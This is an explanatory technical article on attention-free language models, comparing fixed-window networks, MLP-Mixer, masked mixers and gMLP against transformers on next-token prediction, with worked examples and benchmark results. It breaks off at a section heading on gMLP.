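# Can language models do without attention? Feedforward and mixer models trained on next-token prediction

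## What does attention do in a language model, and what would dropping it mean?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Today's large language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. It compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers have built language models that replace attention with ordinary feedforward layers or a table of learned weights, partly to avoid this growth in computation and partly to find out how much of the transformer's success depends on attention.

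### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". "Blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations, while "refrigerator" is not. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

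The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.2 and the text continued with "blue", that position adds 1.61 to the sum. A probability of 0.9 would have added 0.11, and 0.001 would have added 6.9, so confident mistakes add a lot to the sum.

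Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 64 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Lascarides calculates a perplexity of 64 from a loss of 6 bits, since $2^6 = 64$. Bits come from logarithms to base 2, but papers on neural language models mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat.

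In *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Badger (2024) trained transformers and an attention-free alternative for twelve hours each on the same graphics card, using TinyStories, a collection of stories in very simple English. On the evaluation stories, the best transformer reached a loss of 1.71 nats (a perplexity of about 5.5) and the best alternative 1.82 (about 6.2). Both did far better than a model that had learned nothing, which would spread its probability evenly over the 4,096-token vocabulary and have a perplexity of 4,096. The gap of 0.11 nats makes the alternative's perplexity about 12% higher, as it would at any level of loss, because equal differences in loss are equal ratios of perplexity.

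Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Lascarides points out that nobody can tell whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good without knowing the text, because some language is easier to predict (casual speech compared with academic writing, for instance). The tokenizer matters because splitting the text differently changes what the model has to predict at each step.

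### Token mixing and channel mixing

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers known as channels (512 of them in the original model), and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, write one block as two steps:

$$Y = \mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)) + X$$

$$Z = \sigma(\mathrm{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2 + Y$$

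Here $X$ is a table with one row per token and one column per channel. Norm rescales the numbers to keep training stable. The added $X$ and $Y$ are residual connections, which let each step add to its input instead of replacing it.

The top line is token mixing, which moves information between positions. Transformers use attention for this, but the formula allows other choices. The bottom line is channel mixing, which applies two learned matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Transformer papers usually call it the feedforward layer. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues describe, it widens each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrows it again, using the same weights at every position. Attention also recombines channels, but channel mixing never moves information between positions.

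Yu and colleagues worked with images, and concluded from their scheme that the overall layout of the block matters more than the choice of token mixer. An image classifier is weak evidence about whether this holds for text, because it sees the whole picture at once and produces one label, while a language model has to make a prediction at every position from the preceding context alone.

### The attention formula

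An attention layer starts from a matrix $H$ of token vectors, one row per token, and multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get queries, keys and values:

$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V$$

It then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds one score for every pair of positions, which is high when the query vector at one position lines up with the key vector at the other. The dot product of two random vectors with unit variance has variance $d_k$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with vector length, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradients extremely small. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the last multiplication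 uses those weights to average the value vectors.

In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the matrix $M$ is the causal mask. Its entries are zero where a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity where it attends to a later one, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The mask allows a model to train on every position of a text in one pass, so 512 input tokens yield 512 predictions. Without it, the model could predict each next token by copying it from the input. The loss would drop sharply, but the model would be useless for writing text, where the next token does not exist yet.

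With the softmax result named $A$, the formula becomes very short. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, write it as

$$O = AV$$

or in words, output equals mixing matrix times values. Row $t$ of the mixing matrix $A$ says how much position $t$ takes from each earlier position. Suppose the text begins "The water of", and suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled scores are 0 and 1 in the row for "water" and 2, 0 and 1 in the row for "of". The mixing matrix is then:

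| | from "The" | from "water" | from "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| at "The" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| at "water" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| at "of" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The mask sets the entries above the diagonal to zero, and the other entries depend on the text. Changing "water" to "history" changes the scores in the lower two rows, and therefore the weights. The trained model stores $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the layer computes $A$ anew for each input. A real layer does this several times in parallel. Each attention layer in the original transformer had eight heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values, so it computed eight mixing matrices for every text.

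This recomputation lets attention select tokens by content. A row of $A$ can put its weight on whichever earlier token has a matching key, however far back it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares the layer to a content-addressable memory, which retrieves an item by its description rather than its location.

### Three meanings of "no attention"

Removing attention and putting nothing in its place leaves a model with no token mixing. Xue and colleagues built such a model as a control, with a gated feedforward layer where the attention layer had been. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limiting case for its own architecture, where an identity mapping in the token-mixing slot turns the block into an ordinary feedforward layer with no communication between tokens. At "beautifully" in the Walden Pond sentence, such a model must predict the next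 token from that word alone, without any information about the pond. However deep it is, it can learn at best a table of how often each token follows each other token.

A much milder change is to keep the mixing matrix but make it the same for every text. The layer still computes $O = AV$, and the entries of $A$ above the diagonal are still zero, but the other weights are learned in training or set at random and, unlike attention's, do not depend on the tokens. gMLP, the architecture of Liu and colleagues, has a matrix $W$ of this kind, which is 128 by 128 for inputs of 128 tokens. MLP-Mixer, an image model that mixes positions with a small feedforward network, follows the same principle, as do the masked mixers that adapt it to next-token prediction. Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026), in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, give two more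 examples: the Synthesizer, which learns its attention weights directly, and FNet, which uses a Fourier transform and so has no mixing weights to learn.

With a frozen matrix, the output still depends on the text because the values come from the input. The channel mixing after each layer is nonlinear, so a deep stack can still compute complicated functions of the context. But a single layer can no longer adjust its mixing weights to the text. It can give a weight of one fifth to the token three places back, but it cannot give most of the weight to the last proper name, whose position varies from text to text.

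The formula is also a poor guide to which models belong here. Two variants in Xue and colleagues keep the queries, keys and softmax of a standard transformer but don't compute the queries and keys from the current text. One uses random vectors instead, and the other uses a fixed passage of 2,048 tokens. Both therefore have the same mixing matrix for every input, so for this question they count as fixed-weight models.

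The remaining option is to drop queries, keys and their dot products but still let the text determine how tokens are mixed. HyperMixer, as Mokhtari and colleagues summarize it, uses a second network to generate the weights of its token-mixing layer from the input. State-space models such as Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token and update it in a way that depends on the current token. These models have no attention in the strict sense, but they keep input-dependent mixing. If one of them matches a transformer, that is evidence that language models can do without the dot product and the softmax, but not that they can do without input-dependent mixing.

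gMLP falls between fixed and input-dependent mixing. Its matrix $W$ is fixed, but the model multiplies the mixed result, element by element, by another signal from the same input (gating). In the simplest version, leaving out a bias term, the output at position $i$ is $z_i \odot \sum_j W_{ij} z_j$, so the effective weight on token $j$ is $W_{ij}$ scaled by $z_i$. This weight varies with the receiving token but not with how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. Liu and colleagues note that gating yields products of two token vectors, while attention yields products of three (query, key and value). gMLP is therefore a less pure test of fixed weights than its matrix suggests.

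Feedforward and mixer language models mostly test whether fixed mixing weights are enough, and there are good arguments for expecting either result. Liu and colleagues note that feedforward networks with static weights can represent arbitrary functions, so in principle a model doesn't need weights that change with the input. Badger argues for avoiding attention because it focuses on a few tokens and loses information about the others, whose changes leave its output the same. On the other side, Badger and Roland (2026), in *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*, concede that any replacement that needs less computation restricts a model's access to earlier tokens, while tasks such as finding a fact in a long document require nearly arbitrary access.

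Badger notes that a feedforward network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator, so nobody would need any other architecture if efficiency did not matter. The argument from representation therefore proves less than it seems to, and the important question is how good a model one gets with given resources.

### Equal in what respect?

A model's efficiency can be measured by its parameter count, its number of arithmetic operations or its speed, and these measures can rank models differently. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from outside the attention debate. The Switch Transformer contains many alternative feedforward blocks and sends each token through only one of them, so most of its parameters are unused for any given token. It performs worse than a plain transformer with the same number of parameters, but does well against one that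 uses the same number of arithmetic operations or runs at the same speed.

Each way of matching models for comparison has a limitation. Equal parameter counts don't reflect how often the model uses each parameter. Equal operation counts don't depend on the hardware, but they leave out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory and whether operations can run in parallel. Matching memory is different from matching parameters, because much of the memory used in training holds intermediate results rather than weights. Wall-clock time on a given machine reflects all of these factors, but it also depends on the quality of the software and the particular chip.

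The losses of 1.71 and 1.82 come from a comparison of that last kind. Badger fixed the training time and the graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3060, and let each architecture use the shape that suited it. The mixer's vectors were usually twice as wide, since a mixer needs less memory than a transformer of the same width. The ranking reversed slightly on a server with four older V100 cards, which cannot run the fast attention routine available on the RTX 3060.

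Xue and colleagues instead gave all their variants the same number of parameters. This is sensible for studying which parts of attention matter, since it prevents a variant from performing better just because it is bigger, but it does not show which variant takes the least compute to train.

Even a fair comparison at equal training resources holds only for the budget used. Dehghani and colleagues show training runs in which the settings that made the fastest early progress ended with worse final results. A mixer that matches a transformer after twelve hours of training may be behind or ahead after a month, and a single matched run cannot show which.

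## How can a feedforward network be made to predict the next token?

A feedforward network maps a fixed-length list of numbers to another fixed-length list. But texts vary in length, and a next-token model must make each prediction without using later tokens. The main feedforward designs differ mostly in how they handle these two problems.

### A window over the last few words

The oldest design sidesteps both problems by using only a set number of preceding words. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, gave each word in the vocabulary a vector of $m$ learned numbers. To predict the next word, their network looks up the vectors of the last $k$ words and joins them end to end into one long vector $x$ with $km$ entries. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

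$$y = b + Dx + U\tanh(d + Hx)$$

The matrix $H$ turns $x$ into $h$ hidden numbers, tanh maps each to a value between −1 and 1, and $U$ turns the result into scores. $D$ is an optional set of direct connections from the word vectors to the scores, and $b$ and $d$ are biases (learned constants). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The word vectors let the network generalize to sentences that are not in its training data. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a high probability to "A dog was running in a room". If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, the two sentences give the network similar inputs, and because the network is a smooth function, its outputs are similar too.

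The first layer, $H$, has $h$ rows and $km$ columns, so it holds $h \times k \times m$ weights. With the sizes listed in lecture slides from the University of Washington (5 context words, 60 numbers per word and 100 hidden units), that is 30,000 weights, and each extra context word adds 6,000. These were a negligible part of the model, which also had 461 weights for each of about 18,000 vocabulary words, or 8.3 million, mostly in the layers that produce the scores. Bengio and colleagues presented linear growth with context length as a strength, since a full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about $10^{50}$ entries.

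Linear growth in the number of weights with context length looks much worse at transformer sizes. With token vectors of 512 numbers, 2,048 hidden units and a context of 512 tokens, the first layer alone has 537 million weights. The widening matrix in a transformer's feedforward layer has about one million weights and serves every position, while the fixed-window network needs a separate matrix of that size for each of its 512 positions.

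This is easier to see if one cuts $H$ into $k$ blocks, one per place. The first layer then computes

$$Hx = H_1c_1 + H_2c_2 + \dots + H_kc_k$$

where $c_j$ is the vector of the word $j$ places back. The layer does token mixing and channel mixing in a single step, and each distance has a whole matrix to itself. The weights belong to distances, so the network can slide along a text of any length, making one prediction per window. Whatever lies more than $k$ words back has no effect on the prediction.

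### A small network across positions

MLP-Mixer, which Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, in *MLP-Mixer*, proposed for images in 2021, gets by with far fewer weights because it separates the two kinds of mixing. It cuts a picture into $S$ square patches, which play the role of tokens, and stores them as a table $X$ with one row per patch and $C$ columns, one per channel. The token-mixing step works on one column at a time:

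$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}(X)_{*,i}\big)$$

Column $i$ holds the values of channel $i$ at all $S$ patches. $W_1$ turns these $S$ numbers into $D_S$ hidden numbers, $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function, and $W_2$ turns the hidden numbers back into $S$ numbers, one per patch. The layer uses the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ for every channel. An ordinary channel-mixing step follows, and the network repeats this pair of steps.

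One version of the model has 196 patches, 768 channels and a token-mixing hidden width of 384. In each layer, its two token-mixing matrices together have about 150,000 weights. If the model joined all the patch vectors end to end, as in the fixed-window design, a first layer with the same 384 hidden units would have 58 million weights. Token mixing needs far fewer because all channels share the same weights. Tolstikhin and colleagues remark that this sharing is unusual and that, to their surprise, it did not hurt accuracy.

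MLP-Mixer classifies images, so it can combine every patch with every other. Each hidden number is a weighted sum over all $S$ positions, and each output depends on all the hidden numbers. If the same network were trained to predict the next token, its output at position 3 would depend on the token at position 4, which is the token it has to predict. Like a transformer without its causal mask, it would learn to copy the answer and be useless for writing text. *CoFrGeNet* (Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in adapting a Mixer-style layer to language generation.

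The design also fixes the network's input length, since $W_1$ has a column and $W_2$ has a row for each position. When Tolstikhin and colleagues moved a trained model to higher-resolution images, which have more patches, they had to build larger matrices and place copies of the old weights along the diagonal. This method works only when the number of patches grows by a square factor such as four or nine.

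### Masking the weights

The masked mixer keeps the idea of mixing positions with weights shared by all channels, and removes the access to later tokens. Writing $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$, Badger's token-mixing layer computes

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

$W$ is a learned matrix with a row and a column for each position in the context window, and $b_i$ is a learned bias. Each $W_{ij}$ is a single number that multiplies every channel of $x_j$, whereas the fixed-window network has a whole matrix in its place. Badger (2026), in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation*, writes the same layer as $Y = XM + B$, with tokens as columns, so the mixing matrix is on the right and its zeros are below the diagonal.

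Suppose the context window is four tokens long, each token has two channels, the biases are zero, and the text is "The water of Walden". With invented numbers, the token vectors are

$$x_1 = (1, 0), \quad x_2 = (0, 2), \quad x_3 = (1, 1), \quad x_4 = (2, 1)$$

and the weights, before and after masking, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & -0.2 & 0.9 \\ 0.4 & 1.0 & 0.6 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & -0.5 & 1.0 & 0.7 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & -1.0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & -0.5 & 1.0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & -1.0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

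The masked layer then gives

- $y_1 = 0.5\,x_1 = (0.5,\ 0)$
- $y_2 = 0.4\,x_1 + 1.0\,x_2 = (0.4,\ 2)$
- $y_3 = 0.2\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 1.0\,x_3 = (1.2,\ 0)$
- $y_4 = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 1.0\,x_3 + 1.0\,x_4 = (1.1,\ 1)$

The third output helps predict "Walden". Without the mask, it would also include $0.7\,x_4$ and equal $(2.6, 0.7)$, so the answer would be part of the input. With the mask, replacing "Walden" with any other word leaves $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ unchanged.

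Replacing "water" with a word whose vector is $(2, -1)$ changes $y_3$ to $(0.2, 1.5)$, but the weight on the second token is still −0.5, as it would be for any word in that position.

A transformer's causal mask acts on activations, the query-key scores that the network computes for each text. A masked mixer has no such scores, so its mask multiplies the stored weights by a triangular matrix of ones and zeros, both during and after training. The mixer also has no softmax, so the weights in a row can be negative and need not add up to one. When Badger passed them through a softmax, the models trained much less efficiently.

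Gradient descent can change weights that should stay at zero, so the program has to mask them on each pass. *Masked Mixer Language Models* (2024), a blog post on the same architecture, explains that if the program creates new parameters from the masked weights each time, the optimizer keeps updating the old ones and the model doesn't learn. Badger's code avoids this by overwriting the values of the existing weights.

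Otherwise training is the same as for a transformer. One forward and backward pass covers every position, whereas the fixed-window network needs a separate window for each prediction. The last output has no next token to compare with, so the final row of $W$ is never trained.

Because the last position in the window is untrained, Badger generates text by leaving filler tokens after the prompt and reading the output at the last real token instead of at the end of the window. The new token then replaces the next filler token, and the network runs again. The mask has to stay on to keep the filler from affecting the prediction. Once the text reaches the end of the window, $W$ has no further row to use.

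The rows also differ from one another. In the example, the weight on the previous token is 0.4 at position 2, −0.5 at position 3 and −1.0 at position 4. So the same phrase gets different mixing weights if it starts one token later, unlike in the fixed-window network. Toeplitz mixing, the subject of Badger and Roland's work, removes this difference by making each weight depend only on the distance between tokens. Because its weights depend on absolute position, a masked mixer needs no separate position signal. *Masked Mixer Language Models* reports that adding one to the input of the first block made almost no difference.

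Each layer has only one weight per pair of positions. Badger tried two ways of adding more. One split the channels into heads, each with its own triangular matrix, and the other let each output channel draw on several neighbouring input channels. Both lowered the loss for a given number of training steps, but each step took longer, so the loss after a fixed amount of training time was about the same as without them.

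Trained mixing matrices have a fairly simple structure. Badger (2026) found some with nearly identical values along each row, others with nearly identical values along each column, and others whose weights shrink with distance from the diagonal. In most layers, the diagonal weights, which set how much a token takes from its own position, were lower than the others. This makes sense because the residual connection already carries each token's own vector forward.

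### What masking does to the hidden layer

MLP-Mixer has two token-mixing matrices with a nonlinear function between them, while the masked mixer has only one, partly because of the mask and partly because of experimental results.

In every MLP-Mixer model that Tolstikhin and colleagues list, the hidden layer is wider than the number of patches. With four tokens and eight hidden units, for example, $W_1$ has eight rows and four columns, and $W_2$ has four rows and eight columns. The obvious way to make this causal is to keep only the entries on or below the diagonal of each matrix. Hidden unit 1 then receives token 1, unit 2 receives tokens 1 and 2, and units 4 to 8 receive all four. But $W_2$ has only four rows, so its lower triangle ends at column 4, and units 5 to 8 connect to no output. Of the 64 weights, the mask removes 28, and another 16 feed only units 5 to 8. Only the other 20 can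 affect the output, but the network still computes with all 64.

A narrower hidden layer is worse. With two hidden units the masked matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \bullet & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \bullet & \bullet & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \bullet & 0 \\ \bullet & \bullet \\ \bullet & \bullet \\ \bullet & \bullet \end{pmatrix}$$

where a dot marks a weight that survives. The last two columns of $W_1$ are empty, so tokens 3 and 4 never enter the hidden layer. Position 4 can learn about "The" and "water" but nothing about "of", the word right before it.

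Masking only $W_2$ does not fix the narrow network. With $W_1$ unmasked, every hidden unit depends on every token, including the later ones, and no mask on $W_2$ can remove them. Dhurandhar and colleagues faced the same constraint. Their layer applies a nonlinear function before its triangular matrices, and they had to restrict that function to one position at a time, because a function of several positions would let later tokens through.

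*Masked Mixer Language Models* concludes that the only sensible hidden width is the number of tokens, which is true for the plain triangular mask but not for masks in general. *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) had already shown how to use other widths in networks that predict the entries of a vector one after another. It gives each hidden unit a number $c$. The unit receives inputs only up to $c$ and feeds only outputs that may depend on all of those inputs. In next-token prediction, where position $i$ may use token $i$ itself, unit $c$ would feed outputs $c$ and later. With eight hidden units and four tokens, one could assign each number from 1 to 4 to two units. Then 40 of the 64 weights are usable and every unit feeds at least one output. With only two hidden units, numbered 2 and 4, every token can at least reach the last position.

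Two square matrices with a nonlinear function between them would still be causal under the plain triangular mask, so the mask alone doesn't require a single matrix. Badger dropped the hidden layer partly because it did not help. The single-matrix mixer trained faster and reached a slightly lower loss even after the same number of steps. It also kept more information about earlier tokens, judging by how well he could reconstruct the input from the network's internal state.

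But the two-layer mixer in the post's equal-steps comparison had a hidden layer only twice as wide as the context, and the mask cut off half its units. In effect, Badger compared one triangular matrix with two triangular matrices of the same size and a nonlinearity in between. The result is decent evidence that the nonlinearity helps little, but Badger's comparison didn't test a wide hidden layer with a mask like that of Germain and colleagues.

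When the masked mixer uses one matrix for token mixing, the mixing is linear. Two such layers with nothing between them would be equivalent to a single triangular matrix. The model's only nonlinearities are in the channel mixing, which processes each position separately.

### Gating

gMLP, the architecture of Liu and colleagues, puts some nonlinearity back into the token mixing by multiplication. It also has a different layout. A transformer or masked mixer block has a token-mixing layer followed by a feedforward layer, whereas gMLP places the token mixing in the middle of the feedforward layer. In the models they trained on text, a block works as follows:

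1. It widens each token's vector from 512 channels to 3,072 and applies a nonlinear function, as an ordinary feedforward layer would.
2. It splits the 3,072 channels into two halves, $u$ and $v$, of 1,536 each.
3. It normalizes $v$ and mixes it across positions with a learned matrix $W$ and bias $b$.
4. It multiplies $u$ by the result, element by element.
5. It narrows the product back to 512 channels and adds the block's original input.

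Steps 2 to 4 make up the spatial gating unit. Liu and colleagues first multiplied the mixed signal by the same channels it came from, but found that splitting the channels worked better.

"Pay Attention to MLPs" also reports that the starting values matter a great deal for stable training. The weights $W$ start close to zero and the bias $b$ starts at one, so the mixed signal is about one everywhere and multiplying $u$ by it leaves $u$ nearly unchanged. At the start of training, each block is therefore close to an ordinary feedforward layer that treats every token separately, and it gradually learns to bring in other tokens. If $b$ started at zero too, the gate would multiply everything by roughly zero.

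Liu and colleagues tested gMLP on filling in hidden words, where the model may look in both directions. Some of the mixing patterns it learned looked backward, some forward, and some both ways. A next-token model has to do without the forward-looking ones. Setting the entries of $W$ above the diagonal to zero achieves this, and the unit becomes

$$y_i = u_i \odot \Big(\sum_{j \le i} W_{ij}\,v_j + b_i\Big)$$

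This is causal because $u_i$ depends only on token $i$ and the bracket depends only on tokens up to $i$. For example, with row 3 of the masked matrix above, a bias of one, and a single channel in which $v$ is 1, 0 and 1 at the first three positions, the bracket is $1 + 0.2 + 0 + 1.0 = 2.2$. If $u_3$ is 0.5, the output is 1.1, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If $u_3$ is zero, the output is zero whatever the earlier tokens were.

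A triangular matrix does not stop a model from using future tokens if another part of the model reads the whole text. Yu, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP*, where they built next-token models from spatial gating units. They used a learned router to send each channel to one of several alternative units, called experts. The router chose based on the channel's values at every position, including future ones. This version had the lowest perplexity, but only because the router leaked information about the tokens the model had to predict. The router's weights could not be validly masked the way attention scores can. The paper describes two fixes. One assigned channels to experts by a fixed rule, with no learning. The other let the router see the first 20% of the text and trained the model to predict only the remaining 80%.

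Dhurandhar and colleagues pass both branches of their layer through a triangular matrix and multiply the results, so the output at position $i$ contains products of pairs of earlier tokens. In gMLP's unit, one factor in every product is the current token.

### What can depend on the text

These designs differ in whether the *influence* of one token on another can change with the text. One way to measure this influence within a single layer is by how much the output at position $i$ changes when the vector at position $j$ changes slightly.

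| Design | Influence of token $j$ on position $i$ | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | $H_j$, passed on through tanh and $U$ | All the words in the window; always zero beyond it |
| MLP-Mixer | $W_1$ and $W_2$, through a nonlinear function | All the tokens, including later ones |
| Masked mixer | $W_{ij}$ | Nothing |
| Causal gating unit | $W_{ij}$ times $u_i$ | The token at position $i$ |
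| Attention | $A_{ij}$ | The match between token $i$ and token $j$, relative to the other tokens |

The attention entry omits the effect that token $j$ has by changing the weights, and the gating unit entry covers only tokens before $i$.

The fixed-window network can learn combinations such as "this word two back and that word one back". Tanh is flat far from zero, so one word in the window can push a hidden unit's input so far from zero that the unit barely responds to another word. But the network has to learn these combinations separately for each arrangement, since a name three places back and a name four places back go through different weights.

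No single token-mixing layer in a masked mixer can adapt how it weights earlier tokens to the input, though a deep stack can, through its channel mixing. HyperMixer computes its token-mixing weights from the input, and according to Mokhtari and colleagues, its designers describe it as similar to attention.

A gating unit at position 9 can turn the whole mixture of earlier tokens up, down or off in each channel, but it cannot change the weight of token 7 relative to token 8 based on what those tokens are. The ratio of their weights at position 9 is $W_{9,7} : W_{9,8}$ for every text.

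## What did feedforward and all-MLP language models achieve before 2024?

Between 2016 and 2022, several groups trained language models that replaced attention with convolutions, fixed windows or learned mixing matrices. Some of these models matched or beat strong recurrent networks and transformers on a standard benchmark. The measurements hold up, but later comparisons have changed their interpretation. Several of the benchmarks mainly tested how well a model uses the last few dozen words, and one popular test gave the model the words after the one it had to predict.

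### Gated convolutions

In 2016 the standard neural language model was a recurrent network, usually of a type called an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary of it. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, replaced the running summary with a stack of convolutions. A convolution is a fixed-window layer that slides along the text and applies the same weights everywhere. Each of their layers computes

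$$h(X) = (X * W + b) \odot \sigma(X * V + c)$$

At each position, $X * W$ is a learned linear function of the last few word vectors, mostly four to six of them. $X * V$ is a second such function of the same vectors, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Multiplying $X * W$ by $\sigma(X * V)$ lets the network turn each channel up or down depending on the nearby words. Padding the start of the text with zeros keeps the window from covering later words.

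One layer reaches only a few words back, but the next layer's inputs already combine several words, so the reach grows with depth. The largest model for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, had 14 layers, whose window sizes add up to a reach of 47 words. Its test perplexity was 37.2, compared with 44.9 for an eight-layer version with a reach of 25 words and 48.7 for an earlier LSTM. On Billion Word, a benchmark of single sentences in shuffled order, the best convolutional model had a perplexity of 31.9 after two weeks on eight graphics cards, and the best comparable LSTM had 30.6 after three weeks on 32.

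Much of this depended on the gates. Without them, a deep stack of convolutions had a perplexity of 115 on Billion Word, far worse than the 67.6 of a model based only on counts of five-word sequences. Multiplying two linear mixtures of the same words, without $\sigma$, lowered perplexity to 61, and adding $\sigma$ lowered it by roughly another 20 points. On a third dataset, Gigaword, the convolutional model reached 29.4 and an ordinary fully connected network 55.6.

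Dauphin and colleagues also varied how many preceding words their models could use. Perplexity improved quickly as the context grew to about 20 words and very little beyond 40, even on WikiText-103, where an article averages about 4,000 words. They concluded that language modeling does not strictly need the unlimited context of a recurrent network.

Two years later, Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, trained a transformer with about as many parameters as the convolutional model (247 million against 229 million) and reached a perplexity of 18.7 on WikiText-103, half that of the convolutional model. Some of the improvement came from a better way of storing word vectors, which is unrelated to attention. Their transformer without this change is a fairer comparison, and it reached 22.18 on WikiText-103 and 27.06 on Billion Word. The convolutional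 models trailed it by 0.52 nats on WikiText-103, which contains whole articles, but by only 0.16 nats on Billion Word, which contains isolated sentences. Those sentences average about 20 words, so a window of a few dozen words covers almost all of the context.

The transformer also kept improving far beyond 40 words of context. Baevski and Auli's model had a perplexity of 20.51 when they scored the test articles in separate blocks of up to 512 tokens. Perplexity fell to 18.70 when they trained on blocks of 3,072 tokens and gave the model up to 2,560 earlier tokens before each stretch it had to predict. So the plateau at 40 words was a limit of the convolutional model, and distant text helps if a model can pick out the useful parts.

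### The 2003 design with modern training

The same pattern appears within a single experiment in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*. Sun and Iyyer (2021) asked how much of the fixed-window network's poor reputation came from its design and how much from the hardware and training methods of 2003. They rebuilt Bengio and colleagues' network at its original size, and it had a validation perplexity of 216 on WikiText-103. Making the network much wider, with 221 million parameters, lowered the perplexity only to 128.2.

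Sun and Iyyer then stacked 16 feedforward layers on top of the joined word vectors and added transformer techniques, including residual connections, normalization and the Adam optimizer. With a 15-word window, this model reached a perplexity of 41.9. It depended heavily on these techniques. A close variant had a perplexity of 660 without residual connections and 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

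They also gave the network rough information about the words before the window. A few learned filters (one-dimensional convolutions) turned the vectors of all those earlier words into extra inputs for the first feedforward layer. The filters' weights do not depend on the text, so they add a small amount of fixed token mixing. The filters lowered perplexity from 41.9 to 31.7, compared with 37.7 for a plain average of the earlier words. The transformer they trained for comparison, also with 148 million parameters, reached 25.0.

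Even these crude fixed filters closed a little over half of the gap in nats between the window-only model and the transformer (0.28 out of 0.52). The transformer baseline was not especially strong, though. Baevski and Auli's larger model, scored in 512-token blocks, had already reached a perplexity of 19.79 on the same validation articles.

Sun and Iyyer trained both kinds of model on inputs cut to between 3 and 50 tokens, this time without the filters for distant words, to see how the gap depends on context length. The fixed-window network was better than the transformer with fewer than about 20 tokens, plausibly because it has a separate matrix for each distance. Its perplexity fell from 87 with three tokens to about 40 with fifty, where it flattened out, while the transformer's kept falling.

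This led them to build a hybrid that replaced the transformer's first attention layer with the fixed-window layer, which lowered validation perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1. But a transformer whose first attention layer could only use the previous five tokens also reached 24.1. So the gain came from restricting the first layer to nearby tokens, which attention could do as well as a feedforward layer.

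Models with similar average loss can differ greatly in how well they use long context. On ordinary passages from LAMBADA, a dataset of narrative text, the fixed-window network had a validation perplexity of 44.8 and the transformer 42.1, a gap of 0.06 nats. LAMBADA also has a hand-picked test set of passages whose last word is predictable only from the longer context. The transformer guessed that word correctly 30.6% of the time, and the fixed-window network 0.4% of the time. On a control set without this requirement, the transformer scored 35.8% and the fixed-window network 30.5%. The network's filters for distant words evidently captured useful information about the topic, but almost none that helped it find a particular word.

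The fixed-window network trained faster than the transformer, taking 32 hours against 40 on WikiText-103 and 45 against 102 on LAMBADA. Comparing the two at equal parameter counts therefore understates how well it did for its training time. But the 20% shorter training time on WikiText-103 is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.24 nats.

### gMLP and the hidden-word test

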